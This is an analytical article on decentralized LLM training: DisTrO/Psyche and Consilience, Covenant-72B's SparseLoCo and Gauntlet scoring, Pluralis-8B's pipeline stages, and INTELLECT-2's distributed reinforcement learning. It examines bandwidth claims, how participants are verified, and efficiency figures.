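Nous Research's best-known figure, an 857-fold reduction, comes from an earlier document, *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, August 2024). It introduced Distributed Training Over-the-Internet (DisTrO), a family of optimizers that grew out of DeMo. The researchers published their results first and promised to release the method later. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 105 billion tokens with 32 H100s, once with AdamW and full gradients and once with DisTrO. The DisTrO model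 ended with a slightly lower loss (2.373 compared with 2.449), again with the same settings for both optimizers.

According to the report, each node received 74.4 GB per step in the ordinary run and 86.8 MB with DisTrO. The second number is 31 messages of 2.8 MB, one from each of the other nodes. The first is 31 times 2.4 GB, which is the size of one full gradient at 16 bits per number. The baseline therefore appears to be a network in which every node sends its whole gradient to every other node, and nobody trains large models that way. A ring all-reduce needs much less:

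| 1.2 billion parameters, 32 nodes | Received by each node per step | Compared with DisTrO |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients from every other node | 74.4 GB | 857 times as much |
| Full gradients by ring all-reduce | 4.65 GB | 54 times as much |
| DisTrO | 86.8 MB | |

DisTrO therefore cuts downloads about 54-fold compared with ring all-reduce, the method developers would otherwise use. This saving shrinks as the network grows, because each node's downloads increase with the number of nodes under DisTrO but stay about the same under ring all-reduce. With about 1,700 nodes, the two methods' downloads would be equal. The 857-fold figure does not reflect this decline, because its baseline also grows with the network.

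The larger figures have less evidence behind them. In the DisTrO report, Peng and colleagues base a reduction of 1,000 to 3,000 times on preliminary tests, and mention 10,000 times only for post-training and fine-tuning. But the report's summary gives "four to five orders of magnitude", or at least 10,000 times, for pretraining as well. By December 2024, VentureBeat had reported reductions of up to 10,000 times during pretraining. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* then gave 1,000 to 10,000 times "in every step of a training run", without separating pretraining from fine-tuning.

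*Distributed AI Training at Global Scale*, a customer story from iroh, which makes Psyche's networking software, claims a smaller reduction. It says Psyche lowers the bandwidth needed between machines tenfold, from 10 gigabits per second to 1. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because required bandwidth is not the same as data per step. The tenfold figure is probably the better guide for anyone who wants to take part, but 1 gigabit per second is still about 17 times Epoch AI's figure for a typical home upload.

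### Sending only signs, and training during the exchange

For Psyche, Nous Research made two changes to DeMo. The first was to send only the sign and position of each coefficient, which made messages more than three times smaller. According to Nous Research, the size of a coefficient adds practically no useful information.

Sending only the signs of the coefficients can plausibly work because DeMo already uses only the sign of the combined value when it updates a weight, and because a node sends only its largest coefficients, all of which are fairly large. But discarding the sizes changes how the coefficients add up, since one that barely made it into the top k counts as much as the largest one in the block. Nous Research gives no measurements of how this affects the finished model.

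The second change was to overlap communication with computing. In the DisTrO report, Peng and colleagues estimated that a node downloading at 100 megabits per second would need 6.9 seconds to receive one step's messages. A step in their experiment took about 2.9 seconds. Without overlap, such a node would spend about 70% of its time waiting.

In Psyche, a node starts on the next step while the previous step's results are still arriving. The results of step 0 enter the model just before step 2, those of step 1 just before step 3, and so on. Each gradient is therefore computed with weights that lack the latest update. With Prime Intellect's PCCL, the delay is a whole round.

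Overlap can hide an exchange completely only if the exchange takes less time than the computing. Nous Research expects this to get easier with larger models because, it says, messages grow more slowly than the number of parameters. In the DeMo experiments, however, messages at k = 16 grew from 14.9 MB to 55.2 MB between the two model sizes, exactly in proportion to the parameters. Messages would grow more slowly only if developers could lower k for larger models without harming them. In the DisTrO report, Peng and colleagues speculated that this was possible but said they didn't yet know.

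### How Psyche coordinates a run

Psyche's coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain, stores the list of participants and the current phase of the run. It also supplies random numbers that determine which node trains on which text. The model and the updates that nodes exchange travel outside the blockchain, which would be far too slow to carry them.

Nodes send updates directly to each other. When a node finishes a step, it announces its result to the network with a hash, a short code computed from the result file. The other nodes download the file and can use the hash to check that they received the right one. Many machines sit behind firewalls that block incoming connections, so the networking software has both sides try to connect at the same moment, which opens a temporary path. This works in about 90% of cases, and relay servers carry the rest of the traffic.

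DeMo's uploads are small only if something else, such as a central server, copies each node's message to all the others. In a purely peer-to-peer network, the nodes have to make those copies themselves, so on average each uploads as much as it downloads. According to the DisTrO report by Peng and colleagues, each node in a 32-node network of this kind would have to send 86.8 MB per step instead of 2.8 MB.

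A run consists of epochs of, for example, 500 steps. Nodes normally join and leave between epochs:

1. The coordinator waits until enough nodes have connected.
2. The nodes download the latest model, either from the model-sharing site Hugging Face or in pieces from each other.
3. They train, exchanging results at every step.
4. At the end of the epoch, some of them save a copy of the model, and the cycle starts again.

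The run pauses while newcomers download the model, as INTELLECT-1 did with its blocking joins. If a node disappears during an epoch, the others report it to the coordinator. After enough reports, the coordinator removes the node, and the others train on its share of the text. If too few nodes remain, training stops until more arrive.

At each step, the coordinator picks random nodes as *witnesses*, which train like the others but also report which results they have received. They keep these reports short by using Bloom filters, lists of bits that can occasionally show a missing result as received but never show a received result as missing. The run continues only if enough witnesses report.

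Witnesses confirm that a node delivered a result, but not that the result is any good. The hash that each node publishes shows only that a file has not changed since the node announced it, so a node could publish a valid hash of random numbers. Galaxy Research, the research arm of a crypto investment company, describes the hash as proof that the node did the work correctly, which is more than a hash can show.

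Checking the work itself would mean having a second node repeat it and comparing the results. The results would never match exactly, because GPUs round slightly differently and each node's choice of coefficients depends on its own momentum. Nous Research therefore planned to measure the normal range of differences between honest nodes and flag anything outside it. Too narrow a range would fail honest participants, while one that is too wide would let an attacker gradually steer the model. When it launched Psyche, Nous Research said that making this practical was an open problem, which was a good reason to start with approved participants.

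### The 15-billion-parameter run

Nous Research first used the Psyche software in public in December 2024, to train a model with 15 billion parameters. The machines came from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster, all of which operate data-center hardware. VentureBeat reported that the run used H100s at several locations in the United States and Europe. When the article appeared, the run was more than 75% complete, with about 57 hours left. At a constant speed, the whole run would take at least nine and a half days.

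The run continued past 11,000 steps. According to Nous Research, data centers added nodes during the run, which made training faster, and failures of individual nodes had no effect. This is an encouraging sign that the software is reliable, because each message in Psyche has to arrive within about a step. Nous Research also showed benchmark results live. But the announcement doesn't compare the model with one from a centralized run, so there is little evidence of how much the compression hurt the model at this size.

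### Consilience 40B

In May 2025, Nous Research started a much larger run on Psyche's test network. The model, Consilience, has 40 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Nous Research planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as INTELLECT-1 used. The text consisted mostly of general web pages, with about a trillion tokens of computer code. Nous Research avoided datasets designed to raise benchmark scores because it wanted a model that represented human writing as a whole.

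Each node needs a complete copy of the model, and Nous Research had chosen Consilience's size so that it would just fit on one server with eight data-center GPUs. No gaming PC has enough memory for that model, although LambdaClass, which helps develop Psyche, writes in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that individuals could contribute idle machines such as gaming PCs. For Psyche's training runs in general, iroh gives a figure of 30 to 50 nodes.

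While the run was in progress, Galaxy Research called it largely smooth apart from a handful of sudden jumps in the loss. Nous Research went back to the last good checkpoint, as Prime Intellect had done when it lost four nodes at once. It then added a safeguard, taken from the centralized OLMo project, that skips any update whose loss or gradient size is several standard deviations from the recent average. Such jumps also occur in centralized runs, and there is no evidence that DisTrO caused the ones in this run.

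The run stopped far short of its goal. Psyche Foundation, which publishes the models trained on the network, lists three Consilience checkpoints, the last updated on August 14, 2025. Lidin and colleagues later evaluated this checkpoint and reported that it had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the planned total. In March 2026 they described the run as ongoing, but Nous Research had already moved on.

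In the post announcing the change, Nous Research wrote that Consilience had proved the company could train large models over the internet, and that it was now "moving from provability to performance". It also called Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run ever, by both parameters and tokens. Consilience did exceed INTELLECT-1 on both measures, though only narrowly on tokens. The post doesn't mention the remaining 94% or explain why the run ended.

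Slow training may have been one reason. If training ran from mid-May to mid-August, the network processed about 400 billion tokens a month. At that rate, the full 20 trillion would have taken around four years, and the model would have been badly out of date by the end.

The choice of data may have been another. Nous Research next ran a series of small experiments to find a better mixture of training text, and Psyche Foundation's list includes six 4-billion-parameter models named after different combinations of datasets. Several of these datasets consist of educational or mathematical text, which was largely absent from Consilience's training data.

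The early end matters for judging the model. Developers usually finish pretraining with an annealing phase, like the last 20% of INTELLECT-1's run, which tends to raise benchmark scores considerably. Nous Research had decided to release Consilience without annealing first and an annealed version later, but Psyche Foundation's list from autumn 2025 contains no annealed version. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested was therefore almost certainly not annealed, which may be one reason it scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their benchmarks.

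Psyche has since had a lower profile. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company used Psyche, with 24 nodes, to post-train Hermes 4.3, a chat model built on a base model from the Chinese company ByteDance. As of May 2026, the latest Psyche announcement on Nous Research's forum was from October 9, 2025. Work may have continued since then, but there is no sign of a second pretraining run on Consilience's scale.

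## How Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B let strangers join

Nous Research had no practical way to check the work of Psyche's participants, so it made sense to train Consilience with approved ones. Covenant AI and Pluralis Research opened their runs to people they didn't know. An open run must keep bad updates out of the model, because a participant could send random numbers to collect a reward or try to damage the model. It also has to keep training when participants leave without warning.

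Covenant AI measured how much each update improved the model and paid participants accordingly. Pluralis Research screened machines before admitting them and split the model so that each machine had to hold only one piece.

### How SparseLoCo compresses an update

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, seven times as many as INTELLECT-1. With INTELLECT-1's method, each node would have had to send about 145 GB per exchange. Covenant AI instead used SparseLoCo, an algorithm that exchanges updates rarely, like DiLoCo, and sends only the largest values, like DeMo. A round with R nodes works like this:

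1. Node i starts from the shared weights θ(t−1), takes 30 inner steps with AdamW and computes its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t).
2. It adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds: aᵢ(t) = 0.95 × eᵢ(t−1) + Δᵢ(t).
3. It cuts the result into blocks of 4,096 values, picks the 64 largest in each block (ignoring their signs) and rounds them to 2 bits: sᵢ(t) = Round(Top64(aᵢ(t))). This is the message it sends.
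4. It keeps the rest for later: eᵢ(t) = aᵢ(t) − sᵢ(t).
5. Every node averages the messages and updates the shared weights: θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α × (s₁(t) + … + s_R(t)) ÷ R. The outer learning rate α was 1 for most of the run.

Each value needs 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, since a block has 2¹² positions. One block therefore takes:

64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits uncompressed

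This is a 146-fold reduction. The model has about 17.8 million blocks, so each message is about 2 GB instead of 291 GB. Nodes send a message only every 30 steps, so they upload about 4,400 times less data than if they sent 32-bit gradients at every step.

Downloads fall much less because, as with DeMo, each node has to download every other node's message. With 20 nodes, this comes to 38 GB per exchange, about 15 times less than a ring all-reduce of the uncompressed values.

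### The experiments behind SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo leaves out DiLoCo's outer momentum, although momentum helps DiLoCo a lot. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained 512-million-parameter models and found that removing the momentum raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.76 to 2.87. But when they kept the momentum and sent only the largest values, training got much worse. They suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large values that nodes have sent, until those values dominate later updates.

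They argue that SparseLoCo can do without momentum because the unsent remainder also accumulates changes from round to round, and so serves the same purpose. To test this, they gave each DiLoCo node its own momentum and removed the largest 25% of its entries after every round, much as SparseLoCo removes what it has sent. The loss stayed at 2.76.

Which values are sent matters more than how precise they are. Covenant AI sent 64 of 4,096 values, or 1.56%. At that density, sending values from random positions instead of the largest values raised the loss from 2.74 to 3.05. Rounding to 2 bits did no measurable harm, but rounding to 1 bit ruined the model.

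These results come from small models, and the most favorable ones used a higher density than Covenant-72B. With 16 nodes, close to the number in Covenant AI's run, the 512-million-parameter model reached these losses:

| Method | 15 inner steps | 50 inner steps |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, exchange at every step | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 2.77 | 2.87 |
| SparseLoCo, 1.56% of values | 2.76 | 2.92 |
| SparseLoCo, best density tested | 2.74 (3.12% of values) | 2.80 (12.5% of values) |

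At 1.56% density, SparseLoCo is about as good as DiLoCo with short rounds and worse with long ones. Longer rounds need a higher density, probably because more of the weights change meaningfully. Covenant-72B's rounds had 30 steps, between the two columns, so it is hard to say whether DiLoCo would have done better or worse. In the largest test, on a 2-billion-parameter model with 50-step rounds, SparseLoCo slightly beat DiLoCo (2.36 against 2.37, with AdamW at 2.34), but it sent 6.25% of the values. At that density, Covenant-72B's messages would have been 8 GB each.

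### Exchanging updates through cloud storage

Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged messages through Cloudflare's online storage instead of connecting to each other directly. Each node uploaded its message to its own storage space and used the Bittensor blockchain to publish the password that other nodes needed to download it. Firewalls don't block this, and a node has to upload its message only once, however many others download it.

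Storage also gives every message a reliable timestamp, which helps enforce deadlines. But the whole run then depends on one company's service.

### How Gauntlet scores updates

Covenant AI's system for judging updates is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe an earlier version that they used to train a model of 1.2 billion parameters. A validator, a participant that evaluates the others, downloads the updates and does the following:

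1. It runs quick checks on many nodes. An update must arrive on time and have the right format. Each node also sends two weights from every tensor, which show whether its copy of the model has fallen more than about three steps behind. A node that fails has part of its score multiplied by 0.75.
2. For a few randomly chosen nodes, it measures how much the update improves the model on a random sample of text D:
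 loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β × Δᵢ, D)
 Here L is the loss and β is a step size smaller than the learning rate, because one node's update is noisier than the average of many.
3. It ranks these nodes by loss score and updates their long-term ratings, roughly as a chess federation does after a tournament. Single scores jump around too much from round to round to be useful alone.
4. It repeats the loss test on text that it had assigned to that particular node. An honest node's update should help more on this text than on random text.
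5. It multiplies the long-term rating by a running average of the results from step 4. The nodes with the highest scores enter the model, all with equal weight.

Step 4 is meant to catch copying. All updates are public, so a participant could download someone else's and submit it as their own. The copy would lower the loss on random text as much as the original, but it would have no particular advantage on the text assigned to the copier.

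Payment rises with the square of a node's lead over the lowest score, so twice the lead earns four times as much. The designers wanted people to combine their GPUs into one strong node instead of registering many weak ones.

Participants may also change their own training code. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the loss fell faster during the first half of training than in an ordinary AdamW run with the same number of nodes. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants processed more text than required or tuned their settings. The finished model scored about the same as the AdamW model on three benchmarks, but it may have used up to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the AdamW model, so this comparison is weak evidence about efficiency. The scoring still worked well enough for a network of strangers to train a reasonable model.

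Gauntlet tests whether an update is useful, not whether the sender did the prescribed computation, which INTELLECT-2 checks with a method called TOPLOC. Gauntlet's approach is flexible and takes little compute, but an update that lowered the loss on ordinary text while teaching the model some hidden behavior would probably score well. The designers list undetected malicious behavior as a remaining risk, along with a single huge update that is accepted before the node's score drops. For Covenant-72B, they reduced the second risk by scaling each update relative to the median size, so that no single node could dominate the average.

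### The Covenant-72B run

Covenant AI capped each round at 20 contributing nodes. The Covenant-72B report (Lidin et al.) states that an average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates per round and 16.9 had theirs added to the model, which suggests that the validator rejected a fair number of submissions for reasons other than the cap. At least 70 different participants contributed over the run, and the true number may be higher because the count relies on blockchain identities that can change hands.

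The developers set the rewards to attract a few more nodes than the model needed, so that a waiting node could replace one that left. But participation still fell short of 20 nodes, so each step used about 15% less text than planned.

Covenant AI had planned to lower the learning rate gradually over a fixed number of steps, but with fewer nodes the run needed more steps to reach its token target. Around inner step 80,000, the developers therefore held the rate constant for 13,500 steps before lowering it further. INTELLECT-1 avoided this problem because its learning rate was constant.

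Around step 110,000 the loss stopped improving, and the developers lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which they report helped. They finished pretraining with an annealing phase on 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality text, bringing the total to about 1.1 trillion tokens. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark calls the result a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

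### Covenant-72B's compute utilization

Each round had a fixed window of 20 minutes for computing. With 20 nodes, the exchange took 70 seconds on average, which gives:

compute utilization = 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 70) = 94.5%

The comparable figure for INTELLECT-1 was about 83%. For its own figure, Covenant AI counts the whole window as computing time, even if a fast node finishes its 30 steps early and waits.

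The connection speeds are also a problem. Lidin and colleagues say nodes stayed below 110 megabits per second upload and 500 download. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes 145 seconds, already more than the 70 seconds, and downloading 38 GB takes another ten minutes. The same mismatch appears in Sarfi and colleagues' test with an 8-billion-parameter model, which reportedly needed 12 seconds per exchange.

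The speeds may have been in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster. Uploading would then take 18 seconds and downloading 76, close to the reported time. But a node would need a connection of about 4 gigabits per second, which is common in data centers but rare in homes. If the limits were in megabits, utilization would be closer to 62%. Either way, the 94.5% utilization figure probably doesn't describe training over ordinary internet connections.

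### Cutting Pluralis-8B into seven stages

Every Covenant-72B node had to hold a complete copy of the model, so each required at least eight B200 GPUs. Splitting the model across several machines reduces the hardware each participant needs. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted SparseLoCo to models split in this way. Pluralis Research built its whole system, Agora, around splitting the model.

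Pluralis-8B has 32 layers, which process text one after another. Agora divides them into seven consecutive stages: a head with six layers, five body stages with four each, and a tail with six. Each GPU machine, or *worker*, holds one stage, and several workers hold copies of the same stage. The text passes through them as follows:

1. A *trainer*, a program that holds no part of the model and needs no GPU, sends a piece of text to a worker in the head stage.
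2. The worker returns its activations, the intermediate numbers that the next layers need. The trainer passes them to a worker in the next stage, and so on until the tail computes the loss.
3. The trainer then goes back through the same workers in reverse order, so that each can compute the gradient for its own layers.

Trainers favor fast workers and skip those that don't respond. Because each trainer handles one piece of text at a time, about 745 trainers had to run at once to keep the workers busy.

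The activations for a text of 4,096 tokens contain 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits in total. At 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed Pluralis Research allowed, each transfer between stages would take more than three seconds, while the computing takes about 0.3. Agora shrinks the transfers by restricting what the model can learn. It forces the trainable part of every layer's output into the same small space, which needs only about 51 numbers per token. The receiver can rebuild the full activations exactly from those numbers.

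The transfer loses nothing, but the restriction makes the model nonstandard and reduces its trainable parameters from about 12 billion to 8.6 billion.

The copies of each stage also have to stay similar. Each worker updates its own copy at every step, and every 20 steps the workers average a different 5% of their weights, so they cover all the weights once in 400 steps. The averaging runs in the background, and each worker adds the resulting correction to its current weights to keep the progress it made in the meantime.

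### Joining and leaving Pluralis-8B

The 40-day run, from May 14 to June 23, 2026, covered 500 billion tokens. Outsiders could join after the first 5,000 of its 60,000 steps. The run drew 330 nodes from 176 people or organizations, with at most about 60 connected at a time. Nodes joined 669 times, including returns, and left 607 times, or about once every hour and a half.

The Authorizer, the component that admits nodes, required a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, at least 80 GB of RAM and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. It allowed only consumer and workstation cards and one data-center model, the L40S. The machines were still more powerful than typical home computers. Half had at least 504 GB of RAM, and the median download speed was 703 megabits per second, so many were probably servers fitted with consumer GPUs.

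Newcomers downloaded a saved copy of their stage, which was usually out of date by the time it arrived. Avraham and colleagues therefore had them receive averaged weights for 400 steps without contributing, then process text for another 100 steps to bring their optimizer up to date. At about 50 seconds per step, this took seven hours, a long time for someone lending a computer overnight. The other participants kept training meanwhile, whereas INTELLECT-1's blocking joins paused training. The loss did not jump when newcomers became active.

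When a worker disappeared, the trainers sent text to other copies of its stage. Workers that failed two of three averaging rounds shut themselves down. These measures handled ordinary turnover but not every large departure. Around step 38,000, one body stage lost so many workers that it slowed the whole pipeline. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once and the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. INTELLECT-1, by contrast, had to return to a saved checkpoint after losing four nodes.

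### How Pluralis Research arrived at 63% efficiency

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. To compare this with a data center, Avraham and colleagues divided it by the combined peak speed of all participating GPUs, taken from the manufacturers' specifications:

efficiency = tokens per second ÷ combined peak speed in TFLOP per second

With a combined peak of roughly 40,000 TFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second, the result is 4.2 tokens per TFLOP. That is 63% of the baseline of about 6.7 tokens per TFLOP, which comes from published results for Llama 3.1 8B on a centralized cluster of H100 GPUs.

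The figure measures how much text the run processed for the hardware it had, not how much the model learned from each token. Pluralis-8B also has slightly more parameters than the model it is compared with, so each token takes more computation. Adjusting for this with the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter raises the ratio to about 67%.

Part of the loss was intentional. A pipeline moves at the speed of its slowest stage, so Pluralis Research gave the body stages spare GPUs to keep departures from slowing the whole pipeline. GPUs in the body stages were busy only 42% to 50% of the time, compared with 81% in the tail and 87% in the head. The tail was the bottleneck, but the developers didn't add machines to it because more copies of that stage would have drifted further apart.

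Bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference among contributors. Nodes with the longest network delays processed about 40% less text than those with the shortest, but they also tended to have slower GPUs, so the delay is not the only cause.

### The reference run and the smaller tests

To see whether the unreliable network had harmed the model, Avraham and colleagues trained the same model on a dedicated cluster. They stopped this reference run after 27,000 steps, less than half the length of the public one. Its loss was lower by an amount they describe as small but don't quantify. Pluralis-8B's loss fluctuated more early on, when the weights were changing quickly and missed averaging rounds did more harm.

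The reference run used the same restricted activations and partial averaging, so the gap measures the effect of departures, unequal machines and failed exchanges. It doesn't measure the loss from the compression methods themselves, which may be larger.

The final loss, 2.41, is also higher than it could have been. Pluralis Research had set the learning rate to fall over 154,900 steps, enough for one pass through the 1.3-trillion-token dataset. When the run stopped at 60,000 steps, the rate was still above 60% of its peak, so the run never reached the final phase of low learning rates, when the loss usually drops further.

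Tests on a model of about 1 billion parameters give a clearer idea of what such a run can tolerate:

- **Routing:** When trainers sent the gradient back through different workers than those that had processed the text, the loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 higher. Copies of a stage are similar but not interchangeable.
- **Unequal speeds:** Training stayed close to a run with identical workers even when the fastest processed ten times as much text as the slowest. Under extra stress, with slow connections and 36 new workers, progress slowed until seven of them had shut themselves down.
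- **Failed averaging:** Training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of workers completed the averaging rounds. It recovered once the faulty workers were gone.

The 85% threshold comes from a single run and could differ for larger models. More importantly, all these tests simulate slow or broken machines, and none includes a participant who deliberately sends harmful weights.

### What the operators still controlled

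| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Registration on Bittensor | Authorizer run by Pluralis Research |
| Defense against bad updates | Validator scores each node's effect on the loss | Authorizer checks identity, hardware and software |
| Averaging | Every node, using the validator's list | Only Pluralis Research's nodes |
| Complete model | Every node | Pluralis Research only |
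| Indispensable services | Bittensor, Cloudflare | Pluralis Research's head and tail stages |

Pluralis Research did more of the work itself. It ran all eight head workers, all 16 tail workers and four workers in each body stage, so every token passed through its machines at both the head and the tail. The head and tail workers alone had 30% of the combined peak speed. If the company used the same GPUs in the body stages, it supplied a little over half of the total. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that this run was not decentralized and needed specific Pluralis nodes.

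They also write that no single party ever has the full model. This is true of the contributors, since even someone with a worker in all five body stages would have lacked the head and the tail. But Pluralis Research had workers in every stage and saved regular checkpoints, so it had every part of the model.

Its defense against sabotage is also weaker than Gauntlet. The Authorizer checks that a newcomer runs the official software unmodified, which is difficult to guarantee on a machine that someone else controls. After admission, the averaging procedure doesn't test whether a contributor's weights make the model better or worse. There were no known attacks on the run, but Pluralis paid less attention to the possibility than Covenant AI did.

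Covenant AI gave up more control over who could influence the model, but it still chose the architecture and training text and changed the learning rates during training. In the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator that had deposited the most Bittensor tokens alone decided which updates counted, and it supplied the official copy of the model. Participants could ignore its choices, but their copies would drift from the official one and their scores would fall.

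The run also depended on Bittensor to pay participants. When Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, it accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, who had co-written the Gauntlet paper, of suspending these payments. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves said he had no power to suspend them and denied forcing the company out. Pluralis-8B didn't depend on an outside network in this way, but Pluralis Research could remove any participant by refusing to renew the credential its Authorizer had issued.

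## How INTELLECT-2 spread reinforcement learning across contributors

In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had outside contributors generate answers to math and coding problems, and a trusted central cluster did all the training on those answers. This was a simpler job than helping to compute a model's updates, which Covenant AI and Pluralis Research let strangers do. Both therefore had to handle large sets of numbers from machines they didn't control.

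The run started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) from the Chinese company Alibaba. QwQ-32B had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and Prime Intellect added two weeks of it. INTELLECT-2 is therefore evidence about spreading reinforcement learning over the internet, not about pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model that way.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to divide

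In pretraining, the nodes have to combine their gradients or pseudo-gradients before they can continue. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating rollouts, which are text, and each worker can generate them independently of the others.

Rollouts are also small. Each INTELLECT-2 step used 4,096 rollouts of at most about 32,000 tokens each. Each token took roughly 4 bytes for the text and 8 for a proof that the worker used the right model, so all the workers together uploaded at most about 1.6 GB per step. A single 32-bit gradient for a model of this size takes 128 GB.

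Generating text needs less memory than training because a worker stores the weights but no gradients or optimizer state. In the launch post, Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that a machine with four RTX 3090 consumer gaming cards was enough to take part. If a worker leaves, the cluster loses only some unfinished answers and waits a little longer for its batch.

Delay harms rollouts less than gradients. A gradient computed on old weights may point in a slightly wrong direction for the new ones, but a correct solution from a slightly outdated model is still correct, and the trainer can compute a fresh gradient from it. Jaghouar and colleagues give this as their main reason for delaying the rollouts rather than the weight updates.

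### One cycle of the run

PRIME-RL, the software Prime Intellect wrote for the run, separates training from generation completely. The two sides exchange only files, in this cycle:

1. The training cluster publishes new weights, a file of 62 GB. A program called SHARDCAST cuts the file into pieces and sends them to the workers through relay servers.
2. Each worker asks a central counter which step still needs rollouts. It then draws problems at random and writes 16 answers to each.
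3. The worker scores its own answers. A math answer gets 1 point if it matches the known solution, and a program gets 1 point if it passes every test. Anything else gets 0.
4. The worker uploads its answers, scores and proofs. Validators check the file with TOPLOC, a method for verifying that a worker ran the right model, and with several simpler tests. Accepted files go to the training cluster.
5. Once the cluster has 16 answers to each of 256 problems, it makes eight weight updates, using 512 answers for each.

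SHARDCAST works like the networks that deliver online video. Workers start downloading the first pieces before the relays have the whole file. Each worker picks relays at random, favoring those that have recently been fast and reliable, because the fastest relay would be overloaded if every worker chose it. After the download, the worker compares the file's hash with the one the training cluster published. If they differ, the worker discards the file and waits for the next version, because a second download would probably finish too late to be useful.

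Letting workers pass the weights to each other would have reduced the load on the relays. Prime Intellect decided against this because it would have revealed the workers' IP addresses to one another and exposed them to attacks.

### Teaching the model to keep to a budget

Prime Intellect also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks. Each prompt included a target length, and the reward depended on how close the answer came to it:

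total reward = task reward − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

An answer lost 0.3 points if it missed its target length by 1,000 tokens, and a miss of 3,333 tokens was enough to cancel the reward for a correct solution. An experimental run, TARGET-SHORT, used targets of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, while the main run, TARGET-LONG, used 2,000 to 10,000.

Length budgets could also have helped with unequal hardware. The plan at launch was to give slow workers problems with short budgets, so that they would finish at about the same time as fast ones. That works best if the model keeps to its budget, which INTELLECT-2 never learned to do reliably. The length penalties fell during both runs, but much more slowly than in tests with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Jaghouar and colleagues say the runs were too short for the penalties to converge, and they don't know whether a heavier penalty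 would have helped.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The training cluster used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model being trained. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. In its simplest form, the *advantage* of an answer is:

advantage = reward of this answer − average reward of its group

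The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of 16 answers are correct and length is ignored, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A correct answer to a hard problem has a larger advantage than one to an easy problem because the group's average is lower.

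To keep the model from changing too much at once, GRPO tracks how far each token's probability has moved. Let r be the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights at the start of the step, and A the answer's advantage. The contribution of one token to the objective, which training tries to increase, is:

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The "clip" function replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. When A is positive, raising a token's probability by more than 20% adds nothing further to the objective. But when A is negative, the formula sets no limit on a rising r. If a token in a wrong answer has A = −0.25 and its probability has risen 100-fold, the two terms are −25 and −0.3. The formula takes the minimum, −25, so this one token can dominate the update.

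Jaghouar and colleagues identified this as a major cause of sudden jumps in the loss, especially in larger models. Their remedy, two-sided clipping, adds an upper limit for negative advantages:

min(min(r, 4) × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The same token now contributes −1 instead of −25. Beyond the limit, its contribution is constant, so it no longer affects the gradient. Prime Intellect set the limit well above 1.2 so the model could still move strongly away from bad answers, and reports that training became much more stable.

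### Training on answers from older weights

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the same GPUs generate a batch of answers, train on it, and then generate the next batch with the new weights. Asynchronous training runs generation and training on separate GPUs at the same time, so the trainer always uses answers generated with older weights. With fast links, this delay can be a single step, but INTELLECT-2 used a delay of two steps because sending the weights around the world took time.

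Before the run, Prime Intellect tested whether generating answers with outdated weights harms training. It repeated DeepScaleR, an existing synchronous training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and varied how old the weights were. Even with weights four steps old, the reward rose along the same path as in the synchronous run. This is good evidence that short delays do no harm, but the test model was about 20 times smaller than INTELLECT-2 and worked with at most 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,000 in the real run.

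Later work suggests that a two-step delay was reasonable and that much longer delays are risky. *DORA* (2026) found no difference in quality between answers from current weights and answers from weights one step old on problems of similar difficulty. It estimates that a three-step delay could lower answer quality by at most 0.34%. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost accuracy at a delay of 16 steps and collapsed at 32. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing longer delays slowed the early training of an 8-billion-parameter model. In tests on Llama models, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that whether training collapsed depended roughly on the delay multiplied by the learning rate, so a lower learning rate allows longer delays.

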